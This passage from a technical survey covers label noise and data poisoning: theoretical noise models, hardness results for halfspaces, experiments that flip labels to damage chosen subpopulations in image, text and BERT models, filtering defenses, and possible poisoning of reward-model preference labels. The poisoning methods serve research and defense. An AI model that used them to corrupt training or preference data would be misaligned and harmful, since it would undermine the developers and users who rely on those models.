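which match the 100 wrong labels out of 500 and 150 out of 500 in the second explanation.

Assuming mutual irreducibility means choosing the explanation with the most label noise compatible with the data, so that noise accounts for as much of the overlap between the classes as possible. The training data can't confirm this assumption. If some plain snakes really are venomous, the method treats their correct labels as mistakes.

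For continuous features, the condition requires each class to have inputs that are arbitrarily strong evidence for it. Two normal distributions with different means satisfy it if their variances are equal, but not if their variances differ. Suppose harmless snakes average 60 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and venomous ones average 80 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Up to 26 percent of the venomous distribution could then be mistaken for a copy of the harmless one. If the venomous snakes averaged 120 cm, this would fall to 0.1 percent, so a failure of the condition may matter little when the classes are far apart.

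Blanchard and colleagues also show that only one method of undoing the noise, the one based on mutual irreducibility, meets four requirements. The method must work for every pair of distinct distributions, treat the two classes symmetrically, respond continuously to the noise rates, and give the same answer when a little more noise is mixed in. Someone who assumes a specific model, such as normal distributions, can drop the first requirement and get a different answer.

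The main application fits these assumptions well. A detector has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, but physicists can't obtain pure training samples of either, because fission emits both and background radiation adds more. The contamination comes from the source, not from anyone choosing which pulses to mislabel. An adversary who relabels one rare species within a class violates the model, because the flip rate then depends on the species as well as the class.

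### Information that no fast algorithm can extract

ERM, as described so far, compares every rule in the class with the data. This is quick for one-label-per-group rules, since one pass over the data is enough to count the labels. For many other classes, no fast method is known, so finding the true rule may be impractical even when the data determine it.

Angluin and Laird proved this kind of hardness for rules of the form "venomous if the snake has every feature on this list". They start from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. It is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that researchers believe have none. For a network with v points, we create v features and the following training set:

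- For each point, one snake labeled "venomous" that lacks only the corresponding feature.
- For each link, v + 1 identical snakes labeled "harmless" that lack only the two features at its ends.

Each feature on the list causes one mistake on the venomous snakes. A list that contains neither feature of some link causes v + 1 mistakes on the harmless snakes, more than any list can cause on the venomous ones. The list that causes the fewest mistakes is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

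The hardness of ERM doesn't make the class hard to learn. Under random noise, a learner can estimate from a large sample how often each feature is missing in venomous snakes and drop the features that would cause many mistakes. As Diochnos stresses, the hardness of ERM rules out only that method, and a class may still have another that is fast.

Parity functions are a more serious case. Each example has d yes-or-no features, and a parity function outputs whether the number of "yes" values in a fixed subset of them, unknown to the learner, is odd. There are 2^d such functions, so under random noise the number of examples ERM needs grows only in proportion to d. A learner can find the subset by solving linear equations if there is no noise, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for random noise. Researchers are confident enough that none exists to have built cryptographic systems on the problem.

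### Halfspaces

A halfspace in d dimensions assigns label 1 to an input x if w·x ≥ b and label 0 otherwise, where w is a direction and b an offset. Researchers have studied halfspaces more closely than any other class, and the results depend strongly on both the noise and the distribution of the inputs.

Halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time under random noise without restrictions on the inputs. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) dates the first algorithm that does this to 1996. For Massart noise, Diochnos describes a breakthrough by Ilias Diakonikolas and coauthors, who found a polynomial-time algorithm whose error against the noisy labels is at most η + ε, where η is the upper limit on the flip rates. This guarantee can be weak. If 1 percent of inputs have a flip rate of 0.3 and the rest have none, the true halfspace disagrees with 0.3 percent of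 the labels, but the learner's error is only guaranteed to be at most 30 percent plus ε.

Freely chosen flips make learning much harder. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) reviews results showing that, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, a learner that has to return a halfspace can't do even slightly better than guessing in polynomial time. This holds even when all features are yes-or-no. If the learner may return any classifier, the evidence for hardness comes from cryptography, as in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022).

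The true labels are easier to recover if the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution or, more generally, a log-concave one, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Such distributions have a single hump and thin tails. Below, OPT is the share of labels that disagree with the best halfspace.

| Noise | Inputs | What efficient algorithms can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Error ε in polynomial time |
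| Massart, limit η | Any | Error η + ε against the noisy labels, in polynomial time |
| Massart | Gaussian | Polynomial time if b = 0, otherwise time d^Θ(log(1/ε)) |
| Freely chosen | Any | Nothing better than guessing, for learners that return a halfspace |
| Freely chosen | Gaussian | Error OPT + ε, in time of about d^(1/ε²) |
| Freely chosen | Log-concave | Error C·OPT + ε in polynomial time, for some constant C |

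The third row comes from the summary of earlier work in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026). The exponent in that row grows slowly with accuracy, but the exponent in the fifth row quickly becomes impractical and is already about 100 at ε = 0.1. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a learner that returns a halfspace and matches the fifth row's running time up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The best previous learner of that kind had an exponent on the order of 1/ε⁴.

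A much faster algorithm probably doesn't exist. Tikhonov and Vasilyan note that their dependence on d is essentially optimal in the statistical query model, which covers algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) proves a near-optimal limit for all algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors, a standard cryptographic problem, takes nearly exponential time. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this kind of hardness to halfspaces with b = 0. In the hard cases, the algorithm has to detect that there is a halfspace agreeing with only slightly more than half of the labels.

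The last row of the table is more relevant when the adversary has a small budget. The preprint *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) proves that row's guarantee for every offset b and without knowledge of the distribution's mean or covariance. Earlier guarantees with a constant C covered either halfspaces with b = 0 or Gaussian inputs.

The difficulty with a large offset is that one side of the halfspace may be rare. If its weight is p, the learner has to zoom in on a region with a weight of about p to see the boundary at all, and the wrong labels can make up a share of that region on the order of OPT/p. Zheng's algorithm proceeds in three stages:

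1. It estimates the mean and covariance of the rare side with a method that tolerates some corrupted points, and uses them to find a region in which both labels are reasonably common.
2. It learns a halfspace inside that region, with an error there of at most a constant times OPT/p.
3. It applies this halfspace to the whole space.

The last stage could fail if a halfspace that fits the region is inaccurate outside it. Zheng proves that, for log-concave inputs, if the disagreement with the true halfspace inside the region is small, the disagreement over the whole space is at most a constant times p times that amount. The factor p cancels the 1/p introduced by restricting to the region, so the total error is proportional to OPT.

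This implies a guarantee against label flipping. If the true rule is a halfspace and the adversary changes a share η of the labels, then OPT is at most η. The learner's classifier disagrees with at most Cη + ε of the noisy labels, so it differs from the true rule on at most (C + 1)η + ε of inputs. The equivalence between agnostic noise and nasty classification noise extends such guarantees to an adversary who sees the sample, with a polynomial increase in data and time. Zheng gives no value for C. If C were 10 and the adversary flipped 5 percent of the labels, the bound on the error would exceed 55 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

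The guarantee also doesn't protect a rare class. If inputs fall on the rare side of the halfspace with probability about η or less, a classifier that gives every input the common label satisfies the guarantee.

### How the shape of the noise matters

Even random noise makes halfspaces with a rare side harder to learn efficiently. With Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, about d/ε examples contain enough information when the rare side's probability p is close to the target error ε. But the known efficient algorithms need about d/ε², and a lower bound in the statistical query model suggests that efficient learners can't avoid this increase.

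Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, attribute the added difficulty to random noise flipping labels at the same rate everywhere. Their learner averages the inputs that carry the rarer label and uses the direction of that average to orient the boundary. This works well on clean data because all those inputs lie in the thin tail beyond the boundary. But if the tail contains 1 percent of the inputs and 10 percent of all labels flip, mislabeled inputs from the common side make up 9.9 percent of the data and correctly labeled inputs from the tail only 0.9 percent, so more than nine tenths of the inputs in the average come from the wrong side.

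If flips instead become rarer with distance from the boundary, most mislabeled inputs lie near it. When one side of the boundary is rare, the boundary is far from the center of the data, in the same direction as the tail, so the mislabeled inputs shift the average in the right direction. The learner then needs about d/p examples, the same as without noise up to logarithmic factors, even if labels right at the boundary are almost random.

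Mazumdar and colleagues also combine the two kinds of data. A learner can take its initial direction from careful annotators, who make mistakes mainly on ambiguous cases, and refine it with data from careless ones, who make mistakes everywhere. When d is large, it needs only about d/ε careless labels. The lower bound doesn't apply because it concerns learners that use only careless labels.

### Malicious and nasty noise when computing time is limited

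If computing time is ignored, malicious and nasty noise are about equally hard. ERM has an error on the order of η under both, differing only in the constants. Blanc and colleagues ask whether this remains true for polynomial-time algorithms, and the answer depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution.

If the learner must work for every data distribution, the malicious and nasty noise models are equivalent. Any class that can be learned in polynomial time under malicious noise at rate η can also be learned in polynomial time under nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly η added to the error. Since a nasty adversary can do everything a label flipper can, the learner for nasty noise also withstands label flipping.

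With this conversion, older results on malicious noise can be used for nasty noise. Suppose a learner needs m clean examples. If η is well below 1/m, a sample of m examples probably contains no corrupted ones, and the learner can proceed as usual. Kearns and Li showed that under malicious noise an efficient learner can tolerate a rate on the order of (log m)/m. At η = (ln m)/m, a random sample of m examples is clean with probability about 1/m, so a learner that tries somewhat more than m such samples will probably find a clean one. For m = 1,000, this raises the tolerable rate from well below 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent, ignoring constants.

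To prove the equivalence with good parameters, Blanc and colleagues had to make a learner that succeeds only some of the time more reliable. With clean data, the learner can normally simply train several classifiers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. A nasty adversary sees all the data before corrupting any of it, so the classifiers need not be independent of the held-out examples or of one another, and the usual argument fails. A more delicate procedure works, but it multiplies the number of examples by log(1/δ) and a polynomial in 1/ε.

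For a fixed distribution, the two models can be arbitrarily far apart. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, which is a minimal assumption of modern cryptography. For any ratio r, say 1,000, Blanc and colleagues construct a class and a noise rate η for which, with uniformly distributed inputs,

- a polynomial-time algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but
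- no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

In the first case, if the same input appears with both labels, the learner knows that the adversary supplied at least one of them and can treat the input's label as missing. The construction uses error-correcting codes that can still be decoded when many symbols are missing in known places. A nasty adversary can replace the correct example with a wrong one, so the learner sees no contradiction.

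This explains why the gap nearly closes for learners that ignore contradictory examples. If such a learner succeeds under malicious noise at rate η, Blanc and colleagues can convert it into one that succeeds on the same distribution under nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below 1/2. This factor-of-two loss is unavoidable, again if one-way functions exist. Many practical methods ignore contradictory examples. They include any method that uses the labels, coded as +1 and −1, only through averages of g(x)·y, since a contradictory pair adds zero to such an average.

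The large gap applies to an adversary who can replace whole examples. An adversary who can only flip labels is weaker, so the theorem does not settle whether label flipping alone can be that much harder than malicious noise for efficient learners.

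## Do trained models behave like the learners in the theorems?

The theorems about subpopulations concern learners that give every member of a group the same label, based on the group's own training labels. Developers don't program image or text classifiers to do this, so whether the theorems apply depends on what a classifier learns. In experiments, some groups behave roughly as the theorems predict, apparently those that the model separates from the rest of the data. Other groups resist attacks that would easily reverse a majority vote.

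### Why an accurate learner has to trust single labels

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, sought to explain why neural networks fit almost all their training labels, including wrong ones. They typically match 95 to 100 percent of the training labels, even when their accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80 percent. He attributes this to the long tail of natural data, which consists of many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

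A snake species that appears exactly once in the training set may be so rare that users will almost never photograph it, so its label hardly matters. Or it may have a weight of about 1/n, and then there are enough such species that ignoring them all noticeably reduces accuracy. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to fit both kinds of species to get the second kind right.

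In Feldman's basic model, each species is a single input, and the learner can't guess its label without seeing it. The weights of the species come from a known list, but the learner doesn't know which species has which weight. He proves that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × E[number of singletons the learner gets wrong],

where a singleton is an example whose species appears only once in the training set, and

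τ₁ = E[γ²(1 − γ)^(n−1)] / E[γ(1 − γ)^(n−1)].

The chance of seeing a species of weight γ exactly once is proportional to γ(1 − γ)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average weight of a species the learner has seen exactly once.

Feldman's example has 50,000 species and 50,000 training examples, with the weight of the i-th most common species proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of singletons gets nine tenths of them wrong, and its error is about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of 15 percent.

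Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict in the tail, because a learner that fits singletons gets a species wrong after a single flip. But if there are only two labels, an adversary that flips every singleton in this example uses a budget of 17 percent and raises the overall error by only about 8 points.

Feldman doesn't claim that a learner should trust every label. If a mislabeled photograph belongs to a species with many others, the learner can infer the right label from those, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm. He measures memorization of example i as

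Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on all the data] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without example i].

By this measure, a majority vote over 20 agreeing labels memorizes none of them, because removing any one label doesn't change the result. So the learner in the theorems can depend entirely on a group's labels without memorizing any single label.

Feldman also cites results in which limiting memorization lowered accuracy. Differentially private training restricts the influence of each example, and therefore of a single flipped label. Private models reached 98 percent accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 82.7 percent on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), while the same models without privacy reached 99.2 and 92.8 percent.

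### Which learners carry a label over to the rest of a group

Photographs of a real species differ from one another. To extend his result to this case, Feldman assumes that the learner's prediction on a training example is correlated with its prediction on a random member of the same subpopulation. He calls this condition coupling, and Gupta and colleagues adapted it for their δ-local learners.

Support for coupling varies by learner. Feldman considers it intuitively clear for nearest-neighbor methods, since nearby inputs receive the same answer. He shows that it holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. Jagielski and colleagues also credit him with the result for mixture models, which treat the data as a blend of several distributions. He says only that coupling is likely for deep networks, because their last layer has some properties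 of both nearest-neighbor rules and linear classifiers.

If a species has only one training label, a coupled learner that fits this label will mostly apply it to the whole species. With more labels, coupling, like δ-locality, doesn't determine which labels the learner will follow. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also says it is unclear how far theoretical results on the need for memorization apply to more typical data sets.

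### Networks that stop training early

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a theorem about actual, though very simple, neural networks. The theorem assumes that the inputs form tight clusters of roughly equal size and that all members of a cluster share a true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. An adversary may change up to a fixed share of the labels in each cluster.

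The network has one hidden layer with enough nodes, and it learns by gradient descent on the squared error. If the changed share is at most

δ/8

in every cluster, then with high probability the network, after a suitable number of steps, gives the true label to every input near a cluster center. This includes the training examples with changed labels, so the network corrects its own training data. For two classes labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the limit is one quarter of each cluster, or ρ = 1/3.

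The network processes inputs in a tight cluster almost identically, so a small change in its weights moves its output for all of them together. The first steps of training therefore push each cluster's output toward the average of its labels. To reproduce a flipped label, the network must separate one input from its near-identical neighbors. Li and colleagues prove that this requires weights far from their starting values, which takes many more steps. If developers stop training early, the network's outputs stay near the averages.

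Suppose a cluster has 20 photographs whose true label is 1. After 5 flips, the average label is 0.5, which is still closer to 1 than to −1. After 11 flips it is −0.1, so averaging would give the wrong label. The theorem covers at most 5 flips, although a majority vote would still give the right label after 9. The limit δ/8 leaves a margin because changing one label moves its value by at most 2, so changing a share δ/8 of the labels moves the average by at most δ/4. That is half the distance at which another label could become the closest one.

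Jagielski and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that networks can behave like the locally dependent learners in their own theorem. It does show a network labeling whole clusters, but it covers only the case where a small share of labels is flipped, and a locally dependent learner gets the right answer in that case anyway. It doesn't show what the network does once most of a cluster's labels are wrong. It also requires clusters of roughly equal size, which excludes the long tail that Feldman's argument depends on.

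Li and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on MNIST after replacing many of the labels with random digits. With early stopping, the network gave the true label to nearly 100 percent of the training images even when half of the labels were corrupted. After 200 passes through the data, it reproduced the corrupted labels and did much worse on new images. The experiment tested random corruption rather than an adversary's choices. When half of the labels are replaced with random digits, about 55 percent are still right and each wrong digit has only about 5 percent, so the correct label keeps a large lead in any sizable cluster.

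### Poisoned clusters in images, reviews and census records

Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks on four data sets: CIFAR-10, UTKFace (face photographs labeled by gender), IMDB movie reviews, and the Adult census income data. They split each data set into training, test and auxiliary sets. The adversary saw only the auxiliary set. It clustered that set, gave examples from one cluster a wrong label, and added them to the training set.

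Adding 126 mislabeled photographs to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000 raised the error in one cluster to 74 percent. The network was a VGG-16 pretrained on a larger collection of images. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, over the ten worst-affected clusters.

| Data and model | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 14 | 30 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 21 | 52 | 51 |
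| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer only | 7 | 13 | 29 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 22 | 33 | 41 |
| IMDB, BERT, last layers only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| Adult, small network | 12 | 24 | 22 |
| Majority vote in a group whose clean labels agree | 0 | Tie | 100 |

The networks don't have the sharp threshold of a majority vote. Several already lose accuracy at ρ = 0.5, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones by two to one. At ρ = 2, where that ratio is reversed, the networks still classify many members of the group correctly. Jagielski and colleagues report that no group fell to 0 percent accuracy, and they take this as a sign that the networks don't always make one decision per group.

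Part of the damage at ρ = 0.5 may come from clusters that contain more than one true label, where fewer added examples can change the majority. The averages also cover only the clusters that turned out worst, and chance inflates their figures somewhat because each cluster has few test photographs. With 100 clusters, a typical one has about 100 on CIFAR-10 and about 60 on UTKFace.

Two comparisons suggest that the theorems are right about the mechanism. First, on CIFAR-10 with the small network, average damage in the five worst cases was 19 points when the groups were clusters of raw pixel values, and 33 when they were clusters based on the network's last layer, which reflects what the network treats as similar. Second, training all the layers made a model more vulnerable than training only the last ones. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific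 to each subpopulation.

The attacks also worked on some groups that people would recognize. On the census data, accuracy for Black women with a high school education fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent at ρ = 2. Clusters were usually easier to damage than such groups. Error rates outside the attacked group generally rose by 3 points or less, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

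### Defenses that remove suspicious examples

Several defenses try to find poisoned examples in the training set and delete them. TRIM trains a model, drops the examples with the highest loss, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. SEVER is similar but drops examples with an unusual influence on training. Jagielski and colleagues gave both defenses the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know.

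At ρ = 2, the defenses changed the damage to four UTKFace clusters as follows, measured in percentage points of added error. Only the model's last layer was trained.

| Cluster | No defense | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely undid the attack on the first cluster but made results on the fourth slightly worse. On the movie reviews, it didn't help the model with only its last layers trained, but it reduced the damage to the fully trained model by about 8 points.

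Jagielski and colleagues use three synthetic groups of 20 points each to illustrate how TRIM can fail. They add 30 mislabeled points to one group, and a logistic regression learns the wrong label there. The correctly labeled points in that group then have the highest loss, so TRIM removes them and keeps the mislabeled ones.

A learner that labels each group separately would always fail in this way at ρ = 2, because most of the labels are wrong. TRIM's success on the first cluster therefore suggests that the model used correct labels from outside the cluster, which made the wrong ones easier to detect. Using labels from neighboring groups violates the locality assumption, and without that assumption the theorem does not rule out a defense.

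Two more defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, were designed for backdoor attacks and look for unusual patterns in a network's internal representations. On one UTKFace cluster, activation clustering found all the poisoned examples but deleted more than a quarter of the training set along with them. The damage fell only from 22 to 19 points, and error elsewhere rose by 3.8 points. Spectral signatures found 45 percent of the poison, and the damage rose to 29 points. Apart from their labels, the poisoned examples are ordinary photographs, so a defense that looks for strange inputs has little to detect.

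### Linear models and resistance from neighboring groups

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) asked why some groups are much harder to attack than others. They trained linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, on 15,682 records from the Adult census data. Each group consisted of people with incomes of at most $50,000 who shared up to three characteristics, such as occupation and sex. The clean model already misclassified at least half the members in 1,602 of the 4,338 groups, which left 2,736 to attack.

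The adversary could add records with any features and labels, so these attacks are stronger than label flipping. Rose and colleagues measured the difficulty of attacking a group by the smallest number of added records, as a percentage of the clean training set, that made the model misclassify half of the group. Difficulty varied widely between similar groups. The adversary needed to add 2 percent for female clerical workers whose relationship status was "unmarried" and 7 percent for those listed as "not in family", although the two groups were of similar size and the clean model classified both perfectly.

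Rose and colleagues looked for the model that does best on the clean data while misclassifying at least half of the group, and compared its loss with that of the clean model. The attack was easier when this difference was smaller, but group size did not predict difficulty.

This agrees with the count for restricted hypothesis classes. To reverse a group of m agreeing labels, a learner must accept m mistakes in the group and z extra mistakes elsewhere, so an adversary who adds examples needs m + z + 1 of them. The sum m + z is the loss difference, measured in mistakes. A support vector machine uses a different loss, but the reasoning is similar. If z varies a lot from group to group, m alone is a poor predictor of m + z.

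Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,430 synthetic data sets with two features. In one well-separated data set, the number of points an attacker had to add ranged from about 5 to almost 36 percent of the training set, depending on the group attacked. One group required twice as many added points as another of similar size at about the same distance from the boundary. In data sets where the two classes overlapped, most groups were easy to attack because many of their members already lay close to the boundary.

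These models have 57 features and are trained on thousands of examples, so they are very different from the high-dimensional linear classifiers for which Feldman shows coupling. A flat boundary in so few dimensions often can't isolate one group, and when it can't, the correct labels of neighboring examples protect the group.

### Larger networks and flipped groups

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning runs to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. They flipped the labels of existing examples, which the two earlier papers did not do. They used small networks and logistic regression on the Adult data, four BERT language models on CivilComments (internet comments with toxicity as the label), and three ResNet image networks on CelebA (photographs of celebrities with gender as the label).

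The parameter ρ sets the strength of the attack. It is the ratio of flipped to clean labels in the group after the attack, so the flipped share is ρ/(1 + ρ). That is half of the labels at ρ = 1 and two thirds at ρ = 2.

| ρ | Share of the group flipped | Extra damage in the largest model, Adult | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 82% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | Two thirds | 89% | 45% | 22% |

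The percentages show how much more damage the attacked group suffered in the largest model than in the smallest. Larger models did worse on average but not in every group. At ρ = 2, DistilBERT, one of the larger language models, was less accurate than BERT Tiny, the smallest, in 21 of 32 comment groups.

Model size made the biggest difference in medium-sized groups. For one group of 314 nontoxic comments about Buddhists, the attack at ρ = 2 flipped about 209 labels, or 0.08 percent of the 269,037 training comments. BERT Tiny lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on this group, while BERT Medium lost 82, close to what the theorem predicts.

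In large groups, flipping labels harmed all the models. At ρ = 2, the average damage differed by only 2 points between the language models and 1 point between the image models. This is less surprising, because flipping most of the labels in a large group corrupts much of the training data. The largest CelebA group has 60,026 photographs, and flipping the labels of two thirds of them corrupts a quarter of the training set.

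Accuracy on the smallest groups hardly changed in any model, falling by an average of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA even in the stronger attacks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small groups of this kind appears infeasible.

### Why the smallest groups resist

In theory, small groups take the fewest flips to corrupt because they have the fewest labels. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they scaled the number of flips to the size of the group. But at a fixed ρ, a majority vote would suffer the same damage in a group of 40 as in a group of 4,000, whereas the damage to the networks differed with group size.

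One explanation is that a network doesn't treat these small groups as separate. The smallest CelebA group has 226 photographs of older, slim people with blond hair, pale skin and no beard. Another group has 3,311 photographs and differs only in skin tone. If a network ignores this difference, the two form one group of 3,537. Flipping two thirds of the labels in the small group changes about 4 percent of the labels in the combined group, far too few to reverse the network's predictions for it.

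Each group of comments combines a topic with a true label, and the five smallest groups that Gupta and colleagues attacked all consist of toxic comments, such as the 40 about Buddhists. A toxic comment about Buddhists probably resembles toxic comments about other religions, and thousands of those keep their correct labels. If a model already misclassified many comments in a group, it also had less accuracy to lose. The measurements for these groups are also uncertain because the test set is half the size of the training set, so a group with 40 training comments has only about 20 test comments.

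Small size alone doesn't protect a group. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the ten worst-affected UTKFace clusters averaged only 57 of the 7,000 training photographs, and lost 41 points at ρ = 2 when all the network's layers were trained. Those clusters came from a network's representation of the images, while Gupta and colleagues used annotations by people. Comparing the two results isn't quite fair, because the 41-point figure covers only the worst clusters. Still, the comparison fits the finding that clusters from the last layer are easier to attack than clusters of raw pixels.

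Gupta and colleagues suspect that the damage depends on how visible a group is in the data. For groups that made up about 3 percent of the training data, the largest models lost up to 80 points on the census data, where characteristics such as gender are separate columns. They lost about 35 points on the comments, where a few words reveal the topic, and about 25 on the photographs, where the network has to infer hair color or age. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data sets differ in many other ways.

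The resistance of small groups also bears on Feldman's conjecture about networks. Gupta and colleagues measured damage on new examples, so where the effect was small, the network may not have fit the flipped labels, or it may have memorized them without applying them to the rest of the group. In the second case, it would fit the rare examples, as Feldman says an accurate learner must, but lack the coupling. Checking how the trained networks classify the flipped examples themselves would help tell the two cases apart.

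Locality is therefore better seen as depending on both the model and the group. BERT Medium behaved almost like a majority vote for the 314 comments about Buddhists but not for the smallest groups. Even if earlier models withstood attacks on a rare group, a developer can't assume that the group is safe, since a larger model may draw a boundary around it.

### Flips that target overall accuracy

An adversary may also want to lower a model's overall accuracy. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this for logistic regression. The adversary controls a fixed share of the training data, sees the model's parameters throughout training, and can choose new labels to flip at every pass. It kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing while controlling less than 25 percent of the data.

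For comparison, the 2η bound limits the error of ERM to roughly 50 percent when the adversary flips a quarter of the labels, and to less when it flips fewer. The bound doesn't apply directly here because logistic regression minimizes a different loss and the adversary can change its choices during training. That ability makes it stronger than an adversary who must commit to a single poisoned data set before training begins.

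El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi conclude that defenders should worry more about the overall share of corrupted labels than about the pattern of flips. That may be reasonable for overall accuracy, where the two kinds of attack they compared did similar damage. It doesn't hold for individual groups, as the 209 flipped comments about Buddhists show.

### Preference labels in language models

Developers also use labels to shape the behavior of language models. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Each input is a prompt with two answers, and flipping its label means marking the worse answer as better. A group could be all the comparisons about one topic.

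If the reward model made one decision per topic, the thresholds for snake species would also apply to topics. Preferences are often a matter of taste, so the honest labels on a topic may already disagree, and the adversary would need fewer flips to produce a tie.

A reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. This prior knowledge might make it harder for flipped labels to train the model to rate bad answers as good. It might also let the model recognize a narrow topic precisely, so that correct labels on other topics offer little protection against flipped labels on that one. The experiments on subpopulations don't show whether prior knowledge makes a model more or less robust, because they cover classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

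Research on backdoors in language models offers some indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were generally easier to poison, although one found an exception in the Gemma-2 family. But a backdoor depends on a specific trigger in the input, and the model can learn to respond to it without changing its answers to ordinary prompts. To reverse a preference across a whole topic, the flipped labels have to compete with correct labels on the same kind of prompt.

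## What information beyond the training labels can settle which labels are true?

The impossibility result of Jagielski and colleagues does not rule out checking a model against a diverse, carefully annotated validation set. They don't estimate how many labels this would take, but the number is easy to calculate for a learner that gives each species one label.

### What trusted labels cost

If all members of a species share a true label and trusted labels are never wrong, one trusted label per species is enough. Experts make mistakes, though. Suppose each of a zoologist's labels is wrong with probability 10 percent, independently of the others, and the learner takes the majority of v such labels for each species. By Hoeffding's inequality, that majority is wrong with probability at most

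exp(−2v(1/2 − 0.1)²) = exp(−0.32v).

By Hoeffding's inequality, v labels per species are enough to get all of 100 species right with 95 percent confidence if 100 × exp(−0.32v) is at most 0.05. This gives v ≥ ln(2,000)/0.32, or 24 labels per species and 2,400 in total. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and by the exact binomial probabilities 11 labels per species are enough. The number per species grows slowly with the number of species. For 5,000 species, the inequality gives 36 labels each.

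None of these numbers depends on how many training labels the adversary flipped, because this learner ignores the training labels. The developer can still use them to save money. In the earlier example of 1,000 flips among 100,000 labels, with a tenth of each species' clean labels in the minority, only species with 2,500 photographs or fewer are at risk. The developer can trust the majority label for larger species and pay for expert labels only for the rest.

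Finding photographs of the rare species may be harder than labeling them. If a species makes up 0.1 percent of the population, a random validation set needs about 24,000 photographs to include 24 of that species. But an adversary who only flips labels leaves the photographs unchanged, so the developer can pick out that species' training photographs and have the zoologist relabel them.

### Unknown groups and poisoned validation sets

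Jagielski and colleagues point out that this defense requires knowing which subpopulations an adversary may attack. Overall validation accuracy is a poor substitute for that knowledge. If 10 percent of the validation labels are wrong and the adversary reverses the learner's predictions for a species that makes up 0.1 percent of the population, the measured error rises by only 0.08 percentage points. Bringing the standard error down to half that increase takes about 560,000 validation labels.

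A developer could instead group the validation photographs into clusters using the network's last layer, then check the model on each cluster. Suppose 10,000 photographs fall into 100 clusters of 100. A model that is right about everything disagrees with about 10 labels per cluster. If the adversary has reversed a whole cluster, the number rises to about 90, which is easy to detect. If the adversary has reversed only a tenth of a cluster, the number rises to about 18. An intact cluster has 18 or more disagreements about 1 percent of the time, so the developer should expect about one such false alarm among the 100 clusters.

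Developers often make a validation set by setting aside a random part of the training data. If an adversary flipped labels before the split, both parts are poisoned in roughly the same proportion, and a model that learned the wrong label for a species scores well on the validation set. An adversary who can reach a separate validation set needs only a few flips to corrupt it. If a species has 22 correct trusted labels and 2 wrong ones, flipping 11 of the correct labels reverses the majority, and that is less than half a percent of a set of 2,400. The calculation above therefore holds only for labels that the adversary cannot change.

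### Picking from a list of candidates

Charikar and colleagues introduced the term "semi-verified learning" for learning from a large untrusted data set and a small verified one. They relate it to learners that return a list of answers. If the list has L entries, on the order of log L verified examples should be enough to pick a good one.

Conversely, if v verified examples would be enough to learn from, a learner with none can draw many random sets of v untrusted examples, treat each set as if it were verified, and list the results. If a share 1 − η of the data is genuine, about (1/(1 − η))^v sets are enough to make it likely that at least one is entirely genuine. With 20 percent genuine data and v = 3, that is 125 sets.

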